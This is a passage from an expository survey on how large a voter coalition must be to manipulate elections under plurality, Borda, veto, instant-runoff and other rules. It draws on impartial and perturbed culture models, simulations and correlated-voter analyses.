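Here σ is the standard deviation of the points on a single ballot, scaled so that a first place earns 1 and a last place 0. The larger σ is, the further apart the totals tend to be by chance. E depends only on the number of options and falls as that number grows, because the top two of many options tend to finish closer together. The last term, d, is the most that one voter can cut from the lead. Under plurality d is 1, since a voter can move one point to the runner-up. Under three-option Borda it is 1/2, since a voter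 can only lower the winner or raise the runner-up by one place.

Pritchard and Slinko's figures give the following average threshold coalition sizes for an electorate of a million. The last column is for the rule in which each voter approves exactly half of the options, rounded down. With three options, this is the same as plurality.

| Options | Plurality | Borda | Approve half |
|---|---|---|---|
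| 3 | 488 | 846 | 488 |
| 4 | 366 | 472 | 423 |
| 5 | 299 | 352 | 366 |
| 6 | 255 | 292 | 343 |
| 10 | 170 | 203 | 284 |

Of all scoring rules, Borda provably has the highest average coalition size needed for manipulation when there are three or four options, and approving half the options has the highest when there are five or more. With ten options, Borda falls behind because a voter can cut the lead by 8/9 of a first place, nearly as much as under approving half, while the points on a Borda ballot vary much less (σ is 0.32 instead of 0.5). But for the same number of options, no rule in the table is twice as resistant as another.

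An older computer simulation by John Chamberlin produced smaller coalitions. With 1,000 voters and three options, the smallest manipulating coalition averaged 12.4 people for plurality and 15.4 for Borda, while Pritchard and Slinko's formula gives 15.4 and 26.8. They suggest the difference arises because Chamberlin counted only profiles in which all four rules being compared were open to manipulation. Instant-runoff voting, one of the four, was manipulable in only about 30 percent of profiles, so the sample may have overrepresented close elections.

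An average can hide a lot, since a rule may resist small coalitions well and large ones badly. Pritchard and Wilson therefore worked out the whole distribution of the smallest manipulating coalition. Finding that coalition is an optimization problem: choose how many voters to recruit from each of the m! rankings, and how each of them should vote, so that the total is as small as possible. They show that in large electorates under impartial culture we can simplify this drastically and change the answer by no more than a fixed number of voters:

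- We can ignore the supply of voters with each ranking, which is as ample under other scoring rules as under Borda.
- We need only consider electing the runner-up, B.
- We need only recruit voters who rank B immediately above the winner, A, because they can do the most.

This leaves m − 1 kinds of recruit and just two conditions. B must catch up with A and with the average score of all the options. The second condition ensures that the coalition can keep every other option from overtaking B.

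In the previous section's Borda election, A led B by 1,000 points and C was 400 points behind B. There are three million points in total, so the average score is a million, and B has 999,800. Of the two kinds of recruit, only the C, B, A voters can raise B's score, by one point each. The first condition requires at least 1,000 recruits, and the second requires at least 200 of them to be C, B, A voters. Breaking the ties raises each minimum by one, which gives the 1,001 members we found earlier, including 201 C, B, A voters.

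A linear program with two constraints has a paired problem, called its dual, with only two unknowns. The dual's possible solutions depend on the voting rule but not on the profile, so Pritchard and Wilson could calculate, for any scoring rule and any v, the probability that a coalition of at most v√n voters can manipulate.

One rule dominates another if it is at most as open to manipulation at every coalition size. Both Borda and veto dominate plurality, whatever the number of options. Borda is undominated with three or four options, but with five or more, approving half the options dominates it. No scoring rule dominates veto, because veto is the only one that is sometimes immune to coalitions of every size.

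With three options and a million voters, plurality and veto are about equally vulnerable to manipulation by coalitions of fewer than 250 people, and Borda is more resistant than either. Coalitions of 2,000 can manipulate nearly all plurality and Borda elections but only about half of veto elections. With six options, veto's advantage almost disappears. Pritchard and Wilson warn that the impartial culture assumption, which favours no option, is least convincing when there are many options.

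## What can a coalition near the square root do?

A coalition of order √n may succeed or fail, and its probability of success depends on c, its size divided by √n. With two options, we can calculate this probability directly.

### Adding votes to a two-option election

Suppose again that a million honest voters choose between A and B by tossing fair coins, and then k more people all vote for B. A's lead among the honest voters follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation √n, or 1,000 votes. The coalition reverses a win for A if A's lead is smaller than k = c√n votes, or c standard deviations.

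Let Φ(c) be the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point c standard deviations above its average. A's lead is between zero and c standard deviations with probability Φ(c) − 1/2. Since A leads in half of all elections, dividing by 1/2 gives the share of B's losses that the coalition can reverse:

2Φ(c) − 1.

| c | Coalition size (n = 1,000,000) | Share of B's losses reversed | B's overall chance of winning, Φ(c) |
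|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 8% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 38% | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 68% | 84% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

In this table, the coalition's effect grows gradually with its size, with no clear threshold. It needs 674 members to reverse half of B's losses, 1,645 to reverse 90 percent and 2,576 to reverse 99 percent. The returns diminish as the coalition grows. The first 500 members reverse 38 percent of the losses, while going from 2,500 to 3,000 adds only one percentage point.

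### Four ways to measure a coalition's power

When there are more than two options, or the coalition is picked after the ballots are known, the chance of success depends on how we define success. Mossel and colleagues distinguish a specific coalition from some coalition of that size, and changing the winner from being able to elect any option. Combining these distinctions gives four probabilities, none of which accounts for what the members want.

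Three-option plurality under impartial culture shows how much these choices matter. A coalition chosen in advance can change the winner if it has more members than the winner's lead over the runner-up among everyone else's votes. It can elect any option if it has more members than the winner's lead over the last-placed option. If we instead pick the members after seeing the ballots, we can pick people who voted for the winner. Each one who switches to the runner-up closes the gap by two votes, so half as many are enough to change the winner. The normal approximation gives the following probabilities for a million voters.

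| Coalition size | Specific coalition can change the winner | Specific coalition can elect any option | Some coalition can change the winner | Some coalition can elect any option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 0.8% | 27% | 3% |
| 500 | 60% | 19% | 89% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 56% | 99.8% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So a coalition of exactly √n voters has a 56 percent chance by one definition and a 99.8 percent chance by another.

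### Why the transition is smooth

Mossel and colleagues' main theorem describes all four probabilities for any generalized scoring rule. It keeps the assumptions of their theorem on large coalitions. If c stays fixed while the electorate grows, then:

- each of the four probabilities approaches a limit that depends on c but not on n;
- the chance that some coalition can change the winner vanishes as c goes to zero, because of the upper limit in the previous section;
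- for every positive c, all four limits lie strictly between 0 and 1, and they change smoothly as c grows, with no jumps and no vertical stretches.

The proof uses the geometric picture from the previous section, in which an election is a point and the winner changes only across certain flat surfaces. Mossel and colleagues take the point's displacement from its expected position and multiply it by √n. By the central limit theorem, the rescaled points form a bell-shaped cloud whose shape stops depending on n as the electorate grows. Surfaces that miss the expected position move off to infinity under this rescaling and can be ignored, while those that pass through it stay in place. Changing c√n ballots moves a rescaled point by at most 2c, so the problem no longer depends on n.

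If an election in the cloud moves twice as far from the centre in the same direction, its distance to each remaining surface doubles, because all those surfaces pass through the centre. The coalition needed to reach each surface also doubles in size. As c grows, the set of elections within the coalition's reach therefore expands steadily outwards in every direction, and the probability of this set grows smoothly because the density of the cloud has no jumps.

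The probability is always strictly between zero and one. It is above zero because some elections land so close to the centre, where the regions of all the options meet, that even a tiny coalition can elect any option. It is below one because elections can also land arbitrarily far from the centre, and in some directions a given coalition cannot manipulate an election that is far enough out.

The argument for a coalition chosen in advance is similar. We draw the other voters' ballots first, then find where the coalition's ballots can move the point. With two options and fair coins, this gives a probability of 2Φ(c) − 1, as in the first table. If the members can be picked after all the ballots are drawn, the probability is 2Φ(2c) − 1.

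The coalition's transition stays smooth as the electorate grows. With a million voters, the transition in the first table runs from 100 to 3,000 people, and with 100 million it runs from 1,000 to 30,000, a thirtyfold range in both cases. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every one of a list of logical clauses true, has a sharp transition. If each clause is random and involves three variables, nearly all large problems have a solution when there are fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost none do when there are more. The zone between the two outcomes narrows as the number of variables grows, and the curve approaches a vertical step.

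Whether the transition looks sharp also depends on the scale. If we write the coalition's size as n^p, as Xia and Conitzer did, the probability of success approaches a step at p = 1/2 as n grows. The smooth curve appears only at the finer scale c√n, with c held fixed as n grows.

### Is a manipulation hard to find?

The shape of the transition is relevant to the hope, raised by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in 1989, that manipulation would be too hard to compute. They showed that working out a manipulation is NP-hard for a variant of Copeland's method. A fast method for solving every case, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would therefore also give a fast method for satisfiability and thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Bartholdi and Orlin soon proved the same for instant-runoff voting, known in this literature as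 single transferable vote, or STV.

*Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* (Walsh, 2011) sets out, by voting rule, the narrow conditions under which computing a manipulation is NP-hard. When all votes count equally, fast methods exist for plurality and veto. The problem is NP-hard for instant-runoff voting with one manipulator and for Borda with two, but only if the number of options can grow without limit. With weighted votes, such as those at a shareholder meeting, it is NP-hard for veto, Borda and instant-runoff voting with as few as three options.

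A public election with equal votes and a handful of candidates meets neither condition. Walsh cites a method by Coleman and Teague for instant-runoff voting that takes on the order of m!(n + mk) steps. With four candidates (m), a million voters (n) and a coalition of 1,000 (k), that is about 24 million steps, which a laptop can do almost instantly. With 20 candidates, the method takes about 2.5 × 10^24 steps.

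NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. In satisfiability, the hardest cases cluster around the sharp transition between solvable and unsolvable problems. Problems with few clauses usually have many solutions, and problems with many clauses usually contain an obvious contradiction, but near the transition it can take a long search to find out whether a solution exists. Smooth transitions tend to appear in problems that have fast methods, such as deciding whether a network can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points match. Because the transition in manipulation is smooth, Mossel and colleagues suggest that manipulation is rarely hard to compute in practice, even for coalitions of the order of √n, where Procaccia and Rosenschein's procedure gave no answer.

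This argument rests on an imperfect analogy. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* notes that the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once has a phase transition but no cluster of hard cases around it. Simulations give more direct evidence.

### Walsh's simulations

In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) generated elections with up to 128 honest voters, as many options as voters, and every ranking equally likely. For each setting, Walsh ran 1,000 elections, picked an option at random and computed whether a coalition could elect it. All coalition members had to cast the same ballot, and ties went to the coalition.

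A coalition of about √n members, or 11 people with 128 honest voters, succeeded around half the time. Letting the members cast different ballots could not have lowered this rate. The success rate rose smoothly with coalition size, and the curve did not steepen in larger elections, although Mossel and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply here because the number of options grew with the number of voters.

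The computation was hardest for coalitions smaller than those near √n, which had little chance of succeeding anyway. Even then it was usually manageable. For one manipulator and 128 options, the best worst-case bound is more than 10^26 steps, but Walsh's program needed about 159,000 search steps on average, which took three minutes on a desktop computer of the time. With the number of voters fixed, the work grew by about 0.8 percent with each added option, compared with 62 percent in the worst case.

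Walsh got similar results by sampling from real votes, including those of ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. Summing up this work in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010), Walsh reports that almost all of the many millions of simulated elections were easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe.

The earlier study of the veto rule used only three options but gave each vote a random weight, which makes the problem NP-hard. Walsh ran 10,000 elections for each data point and found that the coalition's chance of electing its favourite closely followed

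1 − (2/3)e^(−c).

At c = 0 the formula gives one third, because the favourite wins a third of these elections without help. At c = 1 it gives 75 percent. Among the elections that the favourite would otherwise have lost, the coalition succeeds in a fraction 1 − e^(−c), or 63 percent at c = 1, which is close to the 68 percent for two options. Walsh fitted the formula to the data and did not derive it. It summarises the simulations well but is not exact, since the normal approximation for very large electorates gives about 70 percent at c = 1.

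The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but it was easy here because a coalition rarely needs to split its weights exactly. Suppose the coalition wants C to win, but the honest voters have vetoed C more than A or B. The coalition has to split its own vetoes so that A and B both end up with at least as many as C. Splitting unequal weights in exactly the right proportion can be extremely hard. But k members can be split between A and B in 2^k ways, and unless the weights are astronomically large, some of these splits come out almost exactly right. In practice, the outcome depends only on whether the coalition's total weight covers C's combined deficit against A and B. A real search is necessary only when the total barely covers it, and Walsh estimates that the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the coalition grows.

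Walsh had to construct hard cases. In a "hung" election, every honest voter vetoes C and the coalition has exactly twice the honest voters' total weight, so the coalition wins only if it can split its weights perfectly in half. In these elections the transition was sharp, and computing time rose steeply around it. Adding one honest voter who vetoed at random made the problem easy again, provided that this voter's weight was similar to those of the coalition's members.

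Together, these results suggest that computational difficulty is a weak defence against coalitions of order √n, though they assume that the coalition knows how everyone else has voted.

### When every member has to gain

The results of Mossel and colleagues concern power, but manipulation also requires every member to prefer the new winner. Under impartial culture, as Xia proved, the chance that some coalition of at most k voters can manipulate is of order min(k/√n, 1). Besides the common scoring rules and instant-runoff voting, this covers maximin, Copeland's method and two more methods that elect Condorcet winners. (Xia derives it from a more general "semi-random" model, in which an adversary helps to determine the votes.)

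Until a coalition reaches about √n members, each extra member adds on the order of 1/√n to its chance of success, or roughly 0.1 percentage points in an electorate of a million. In three-option plurality, for example, the smallest manipulating coalition is about as large as the winner's lead over the runner-up. The chance of success is 14 percent for 100 people and 27 percent for 200, so the second hundred members add almost as much as the first.

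The formula gives only an order of magnitude, with an unknown constant for each rule, so it can't be used to compare voting rules, as *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) points out. "Order 1" also doesn't mean certainty, because some veto elections, as we saw, are immune to coalitions of every size. With three options, instant-runoff elections are immune even more often.

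This is because no coalition can defeat a super Condorcet winner under instant-runoff voting. An option C is a super Condorcet winner if, in every set of options that includes C, more than an equal share of voters rank C first: more than half in any pair, more than a third in any three, and so on. Suppose a coalition wants to elect B instead. Its members all rank B above C, so while B is in the race, their votes are not part of C's share and they cannot reduce it. C therefore keeps more than an equal share of the votes and cannot be eliminated before B.

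*Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) proves that, in large electorates under impartial culture, instant-runoff elections without a super Condorcet winner are almost always open to manipulation. With three options, the normal approximation gives an 83 percent chance that a super Condorcet winner exists, so about 17 percent of elections are open to manipulation when coalitions can be any size.

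Xia's result also concerns the best-placed coalition in the whole electorate, and a group assembled at random is less likely to contain the right voters. In *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson imagine an organizer who interviews voters in random order until those interviewed include a coalition that could manipulate the election. In one of their examples, with eight voters, a coalition of two is enough under either of two scoring rules. But the organizer needs 2.6 interviews on average under veto and six under the other rule, because only two of the eight voters have the ranking needed to manipulate the other rule.

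If A wins a large three-option plurality election and B comes second, only voters who rank the options C, B, A can help B by switching. They make up about a sixth of the electorate, so if A leads by 488 votes, the average under impartial culture, the organizer has to interview about 2,900 people to elect B. The number of interviews is still of order √n, but it is about six times the number of switched votes needed.

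### Electing the option in last place

A coalition that wants the last-placed option to win has a much harder task. By Xia's result, its chance under the common scoring rules other than veto is of order (k/√n)^(m − 1) while k is below √n. Changing the winner requires only the top two options to finish close together, but electing the last-placed option requires all m options to finish within a distance of order k of one another. The exponent is m − 1 because that many gaps must be small at once, and each is that small with probability of order k/√n.

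Under veto, a coalition has zero chance of making the last-placed option win. That option has more than the average number of vetoes, and none come from voters who prefer it to the winner. Those voters can only move their vetoes among the other options, so the last-placed option stays above the average.

With four options, a million voters and a coalition of 100, k/√n is 0.1, so the chance that the coalition can manipulate the election in favour of the last-placed option is of order 0.1³, or one in a thousand. For plurality, the normal approximation also gives about 0.1 percent. The chance that the same coalition can manipulate the election in favour of at least one option is about 19 percent. Doubling the coalition to 200 makes the last-placed option's chance about eight times as high, while the overall chance of manipulation does not quite double.

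## What changes when one option is the clear favourite?

The square-root results all describe elections in which the leading options are equally popular. Suppose instead that each of a million honest voters independently picks A with probability 52 percent and B with probability 48 percent. A's expected lead is 40,000 votes, and its standard deviation is still only about 1,000. If k more people all vote for B, they reverse the result about 2 percent of the time when k is 38,000, half the time when it is 40,000, and 98 percent of the time when it is 42,000. A coalition of 1,000 reverses 68 percent of B's losses when support is even, but has no realistic chance here.

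### A lead that grows with the electorate

An expected lead is a fixed share of the electorate, so it grows in proportion to n, while chance variation grows only with √n.

| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chance variation in the lead | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected lead at 50.05 to 49.95 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected lead at 50.5 to 49.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
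| Expected lead at 52 to 48 | 400 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

Whether an election counts as close therefore depends on its size. In a town of 10,000 voters, a 50.5 to 49.5 split puts A only about one standard deviation ahead, so a coalition of order √n can matter. In a country of 100 million, the same split puts A 100 standard deviations ahead.

A clear favourite also makes the transition from failure to success sharper relative to the coalition's size. With equal support, the coalition's chances rise gradually over a thirtyfold range of sizes, however large the electorate. At 52 to 48 with a million voters, nearly all of the rise happens between 38,000 and 42,000 people, a range about a tenth of the coalition's size. With 100 million voters, it happens between 3.98 and 4.02 million, a range about a hundredth of the coalition's size.

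Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that a coalition almost always fails against a single favourite if its share of the electorate shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. Their proof compares the favourite's expected lead with the most that k coalition ballots can shift it. The expected lead is gn points, where n is the number of ballots and g is the average lead per ballot. The largest shift is wk points, where w is the number of points for a first place. A Chernoff bound limits the probability that chance reduces the lead to wk. With a million ballots split 52 to 48, g is 0.04 and w is 1. The bound is e^(−12.5), or about four in a million, for a coalition of 35,000, and below 10^(−86) for a coalition of 20,000.

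The theorem assumes that k is a vanishing share of n, but the same calculation works for any fixed share below g/w, which is 4 percent here. Such a coalition's chance of having any influence shrinks exponentially in n.

Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, proved that essentially no elections need an intermediate number of voters, such as n^(3/4). If the number of options is fixed and voters draw their rankings independently from any one distribution, then under almost all common rules the number of ballots that must change is nearly always zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite, meaning that no number is enough. The theorem covers bribery and the margin of victory as well as manipulation. A single distribution can produce more than one of these outcomes. For example, under impartial culture with three options, about half of all veto elections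 need a coalition of order √n and the other half are immune to manipulation.

### Could any coalition succeed, however large?

We can ask whether enough willing voters exist for a manipulation, rather than how many it takes. The coalitional manipulation (CM) rate is the share of profiles in which some coalition, of any size, could manipulate the result.

Kim and Roush (1996), in *Statistical Manipulability of Social Choice Functions*, studied this rate under impartial culture and found that it tends to 1 for several common rules as the number of voters grows. Plurality with five options and a million voters shows why. The winner gets about 200,000 votes, but about 500,000 people prefer the runner-up to the winner, and only a few hundred of them need to switch their votes to the runner-up to change the result.

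According to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, Kim and Roush found a limit of 1 for Maximin, every scoring rule except veto, and, with three options, Coombs' rule, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the most last places. They also showed that, with three options, the best achievable share of immune profiles for rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike is strictly between 0 and 1. Nobody knows whether instant-runoff voting achieves that share.

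In the two-round system, the two options with the most first-place votes go to a head-to-head runoff. With three options, this is the same as instant-runoff voting, and the CM rate is about 17 percent. With four or more, the CM rate tends to 100 percent.

Suppose A would win a two-round election with four options and a million voters, about 500,000 of whom prefer B to A. If 350,000 of those 500,000 rank B first and the other 150,000 rank C first, B gets 350,000 first places. C gets 275,000, because 125,000 of the voters who prefer A to B already ranked C first. A keeps its 250,000 first places and is eliminated, and B beats C in the runoff with about 517,000 votes.

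With three options, the same plan needs more than 333,000 votes for B and more than 167,000 extra votes for C. Together, that is almost exactly the 500,000 willing voters available, so small random differences decide whether the manipulation is possible.

Under instant-runoff voting, the CM rate stays below 100 percent for any number of options, but it rises to 35 percent with four options, 50 percent with five and 96 percent with 14.

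Impartial culture is therefore a poor way to compare most rules, since so many of them score 1. It also leaves out the clear favourite that most elections have.

### Perturbed culture

In 1967, Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced a simple model with a favourite, later called perturbed culture, to study how often elections lack a Condorcet winner. Each voter independently adopts a fixed reference ranking with probability θ, the concentration, and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly at random. The model reduces to impartial culture at θ = 0, and all voters have the same ranking at θ = 1.

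Suppose the reference ranking is A, B, C, D, E, with θ = 0.1 and a million voters. About 100,000 people adopt the reference ranking, and the other 900,000 spread evenly over all 120 rankings. A gets about 100,000 + 180,000 = 280,000 first places, and each other option gets about 180,000.

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, used this model to ask how strong the favourite must be before no coalition of any size can manipulate. For plurality, the answer takes four steps, written here as shares of the electorate:

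1. A has θ + (1 − θ)/m first places: all the reference voters and an equal share of the rest. A coalition that wants B cannot reduce this number, because anyone who ranks A first prefers A.
2. The voters who prefer B to A are half of those who drew at random, or (1 − θ)/2. No reference voter is among them.
3. Their best plan is for all of them to vote for B, which gives B exactly (1 − θ)/2.
4. The manipulation therefore works if (1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m. Multiplying by 2m and collecting terms gives

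θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

For five options, the threshold is 3/13, or about 0.23. With θ = 0.1, the 450,000 people who prefer B to A outnumber A's 280,000 first places, so manipulation is possible. With θ = 0.3, only 350,000 people prefer B to A, too few to overtake A's 440,000 first places. No other option does better against A, because reference voters prefer A to all of them.

These are expected shares, but by the law of large numbers the actual shares converge to them as the electorate grows. At θ = 0.2, the voters who prefer B to A should outnumber those who rank A first by 4 percent of the electorate. With a million voters that is 40,000, and chance moves the difference by only about 900. The CM rate therefore tends to 1 at any fixed θ below the threshold and, by the same reasoning, to 0 at any fixed θ above it.

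Durand proves that the distance from the limit of 0 or 1 shrinks exponentially, at least as fast as e^(−a(θ − θ_c)²n), where θ_c is the threshold and a is a constant that depends on the rule and the number of options.

Very close to the threshold, √n matters again because the two groups are nearly equal in expected size, and chance variation of order √n decides which is larger. With five options and a million voters, plurality goes from almost always manipulable to almost never as θ rises from about 0.229 to 0.233. Durand's simulations suggest that exactly at the threshold the CM rate approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, which is higher when there are more options, but nobody has proved this.

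### A manipulable election that needs 100,000 voters

A CM rate near 1 does not indicate how many people the manipulation takes. In the plurality election with θ = 0.1, A leads B by about 100,000 votes. Of the 450,000 people who prefer B to A, 180,000 already vote for B. The other 270,000 vote for C, D or E, and each one who switches to B closes the gap by one vote. To close it, 100,000 of them must switch, give or take a thousand. That is 100 times √n, and more than a third of the 270,000.

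In general, the number of switches required is about θn, because the reference voters are the whole source of A's expected lead. The supply of useful switchers is (1 − θ)(1/2 − 1/m)n. For five options and a million voters:

| θ | Voters who must switch | Voters who could usefully switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300, from chance alone | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | 297,000 |
| 0.1 | about 100,000 | 270,000 |
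| 0.2 | about 200,000 | 240,000 |
| 3/13 | about 231,000 | 231,000 |
| 0.3 | about 300,000 | 210,000 |

As θ rises, the coalition needed grows and the number of voters available to join it shrinks, until the two are equal at Durand's threshold. The first four rows all have a CM rate close to 1, but across them the smallest successful coalition grows from about 300 people to about 200,000.

Few people would expect 100,000 voters to coordinate in this way. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* suggests reading the CM rate as a measure of regret, since it counts elections in which a group of voters could see afterwards that they would have done better by voting differently. On that reading, a coalition of 100,000 is as relevant as one of 300. But against a small organised group, even a 1 percent lead is a strong defence under plurality.

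### Why instant-runoff voting has a threshold of zero

With instant-runoff voting, the CM rate approaches 0 as the electorate grows for any θ above zero, because the favourite is then almost certain to be a super Condorcet winner, which no coalition can defeat under this rule.

Under perturbed culture, A's share of first places in a set of j options is θ + (1 − θ)/j, which always exceeds the equal share of 1/j that a super Condorcet winner has to beat. With θ = 0.1, A has 28 percent among five options, 32.5 percent among four, 40 percent among three and 55 percent among two, compared with equal shares of 20, 25, 33.3 and 50 percent. In a large enough electorate, A almost always keeps this advantage, however small θ is.

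In an electorate of a million, θ = 0.005 gives A about 2,500 votes more than half against each rival, while chance moves that number by only about 500. So a favourite backed by an extra 0.5% of voters is almost certainly a super Condorcet winner. At θ = 0, half of all large five-option elections are open to manipulation under the same rule.

This immunity applies only to manipulation by voters who want the new winner. In the θ = 0.1 election, A would win the final round by about 550,000 votes to 450,000, and slightly more than 50,000 of A's supporters could reverse the result by voting against their own preferences. Someone who buys votes or tampers with ballots could therefore still change the result by overcoming the ordinary margin of victory.

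### How the other rules compare

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand extends the analysis to all the standard rules for ranked ballots and finds that each has a threshold, though with three or four options a few thresholds depend on how the rule breaks ties. When the threshold is lower, a weaker favourite is enough to protect the election.

| Rule | Threshold for θ | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
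|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 1/11 (0.09) | 0.15 |
| Maximin | 1/7 | 0.14 | 1/7 (0.14) | 0.14 |
| Baldwin | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.14 | 1/5 (0.20) | 0.23 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.14 | 3/13 (0.23) | 0.29 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.25 | 1/2 (0.50) | 0.73 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score. With five options and θ = 0.1, instant-runoff and two-round elections are almost always safe from manipulation, while the other five rules are almost always open to it. The two-round system is more resistant than Maximin with up to eight options, equally resistant with nine, and less resistant with ten or more.

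Under maximin, voters who prefer B to A cannot raise B's share against A above (1 − θ)/2. But they can weaken A against C by ranking A last. Only people who prefer A to both B and C then rank A above C, and their share is θ + (1 − θ)/3. B wins if (1 − θ)/2 is larger than this, which means that θ is below 1/7. This threshold does not depend on the number of options, because the coalition needs to weaken A against only one other option.

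When θ is above 1/4, the share θ + (1 − θ)/3 is more than half. A then wins every head-to-head vote whatever the coalition does, so every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, including Baldwin, is safe. Baldwin's threshold is usually lower than 1/4 because a coalition succeeds only if the losses it creates for A against the other options add up to more than A's lead over B.

Borda is near the bottom of the table even though, as noted earlier, three-option Borda requires the largest coalitions on average of all scoring rules under impartial culture. That advantage came from larger random gaps between the options, which hardly matter when A has a fixed lead. Under both plurality and Borda with three options, each reference voter gives A one point more than B, so A's expected lead is θn points, and each useful recruit reduces it by one point. Only voters with the ranking C, B, A can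 help under plurality, but under Borda those with B, A, C can also help by burying A. Borda therefore has twice as many potential recruits and a higher threshold.

Extra options make this worse because voters can bury A further down their ballots. If everyone who prefers B to A ranks B first and A last, B's average score per voter exceeds A's by (m − 2)(1 − θ)/3 − θ. With five options, the gap is 1 − 2θ, so a favourite can lose even if 40 percent of voters adopt its ranking.

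The model is crude, but Durand argues that even a very simple model can predict which rules are more vulnerable. Its ordering of the rules closely matches the one Durand measured on real ballots, with a few exceptions. Preliminary work with the Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the more they differ from a reference ranking, also suggests that a slight concentration is enough to protect instant-runoff voting. Both models assume that voters are independent. Not every rule has a threshold. Durand's counterexample uses plurality when the number of voters is even and the two-round system when it is odd. With five options and θ between 1/11 and 3/13, its CM rate keeps jumping between nearly 0 and nearly 1 as the number of voters grows.

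Veto has a threshold of 1 because a reference voter's ballot counts only against the last option, E. A, B, C and D all receive the same expected number of vetoes, so A gains no advantage from being the favourite. The winner among these four leads by a chance margin of order √n, and a coalition of that order can change the result. With three options, a slight lean removes the protection that veto has under impartial culture, because once reference voters have put C well behind, voters who rank the options B, A, C can move their vetoes from C to A without making C the winner.

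## What changes when voters' preferences move together?

In the models so far, voters choose independently even when there is a clear favourite, so the spread of the lead stays near √n. Real voters follow the same news and live through the same recessions. When that makes their choices correlated, the spread grows, and so does the coalition needed to affect the result.

### How much correlation it takes

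In the coin-toss election, the variance of the lead was n because the products of different voters' terms averaged zero. If any two voters have correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) products averages ρ instead, and the variance is

n(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The added term is negligible when the correlation ρ is far below 1/n, so the threshold stays near √n. Once ρ is far above 1/n, that term dominates and the typical lead is about n√ρ. With a million voters, the transition occurs at a correlation of around one in a million.

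At a correlation of ρ = 0.0001, two voters agree 50.005 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Comparing a few thousand pairs of voters would not reveal the difference. But a million voters form about 10^12 ordered pairs, which together add 10^8 to the variance of the lead, a hundred times the variance under independence. The typical lead grows from about 1,000 votes to about 10,000.

In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch describes one way such a correlation arises, as part of working out how many votes each country should have in the Council of the European Union. A "common belief", spread perhaps by a church, a party or a dominant media owner, shifts every voter's probability of voting yes by the same amount. Given that shift, the voters decide independently. Kirsch shows that the correlation between any two voters then equals the variance of the common belief, measured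 on a scale from −1 (everyone votes no) to +1 (everyone votes yes).

So we can express uncertainty about A's support as a correlation. For the table, we assume that there are a million voters and that A's support follows a bell curve centred on 50 percent.

| Standard deviation of A's support | ρ | Typical lead (votes) | Share of B's losses that 1,000 people reverse | Coalition that reverses half of B's losses |
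|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 68% | 674 |
| 0.05 points | 0.000001 | 1,414 | 52% | 954 |
| 0.5 points | 0.0001 | 10,050 | 8% | 6,800 |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.8% | 67,000 |

In *Probabilistic Voting Models with Varying Speeds of Correlation Decay*, Toth (2022) proves the general version for common beliefs that weaken as the population grows. If the shared bias shrinks faster than 1/√n, the lead behaves in the limit as if the voters were independent. If it shrinks exactly as fast as 1/√n, chance variation and shared bias contribute amounts of the same order to the lead. If it shrinks more slowly, the shared bias alone determines the lead.

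### Blocks, neighbours and trees

Even if some pairs of voters are more correlated than others, the variance of the lead is n(1 + S), where S is the sum of an average voter's correlations with all the others. The threshold remains of order √n if S stays below a fixed number as the electorate grows.

Suppose the electorate consists of blocks of b people who always vote alike, and that different blocks vote independently. Each voter has a correlation of 1 with b − 1 others and 0 with the rest, so S = b − 1 and the threshold is about √(nb). With a million voters, the threshold is about 2,000 people for families of four and about 10,000 for blocks of 100. A correlation of 0.0001 between every pair of voters also gives a threshold of about 10,000.

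These figures apply to a coalition that has to gather its votes one at a time. Someone who could convert blocks of 100 voters from A to B would shift the lead by 200 votes per block, and would need 51 blocks to overturn a lead of 10,000. Correlated preferences make it harder to change the result by adding people to a coalition, but they also make it possible to move many votes at once by influencing a block.

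If voters resemble only their neighbours, S stays small. For example, if a million voters stand in a line and each copies the previous voter half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, adjacent voters have a correlation of 1/2, voters two places apart 1/4, and so on. Adding these correlations in both directions gives S = 2, so the typical lead is 1,732 votes, √3 times as large as under independence. A coalition of 1,000 then reverses 44 percent of B's losses instead of 68 percent.

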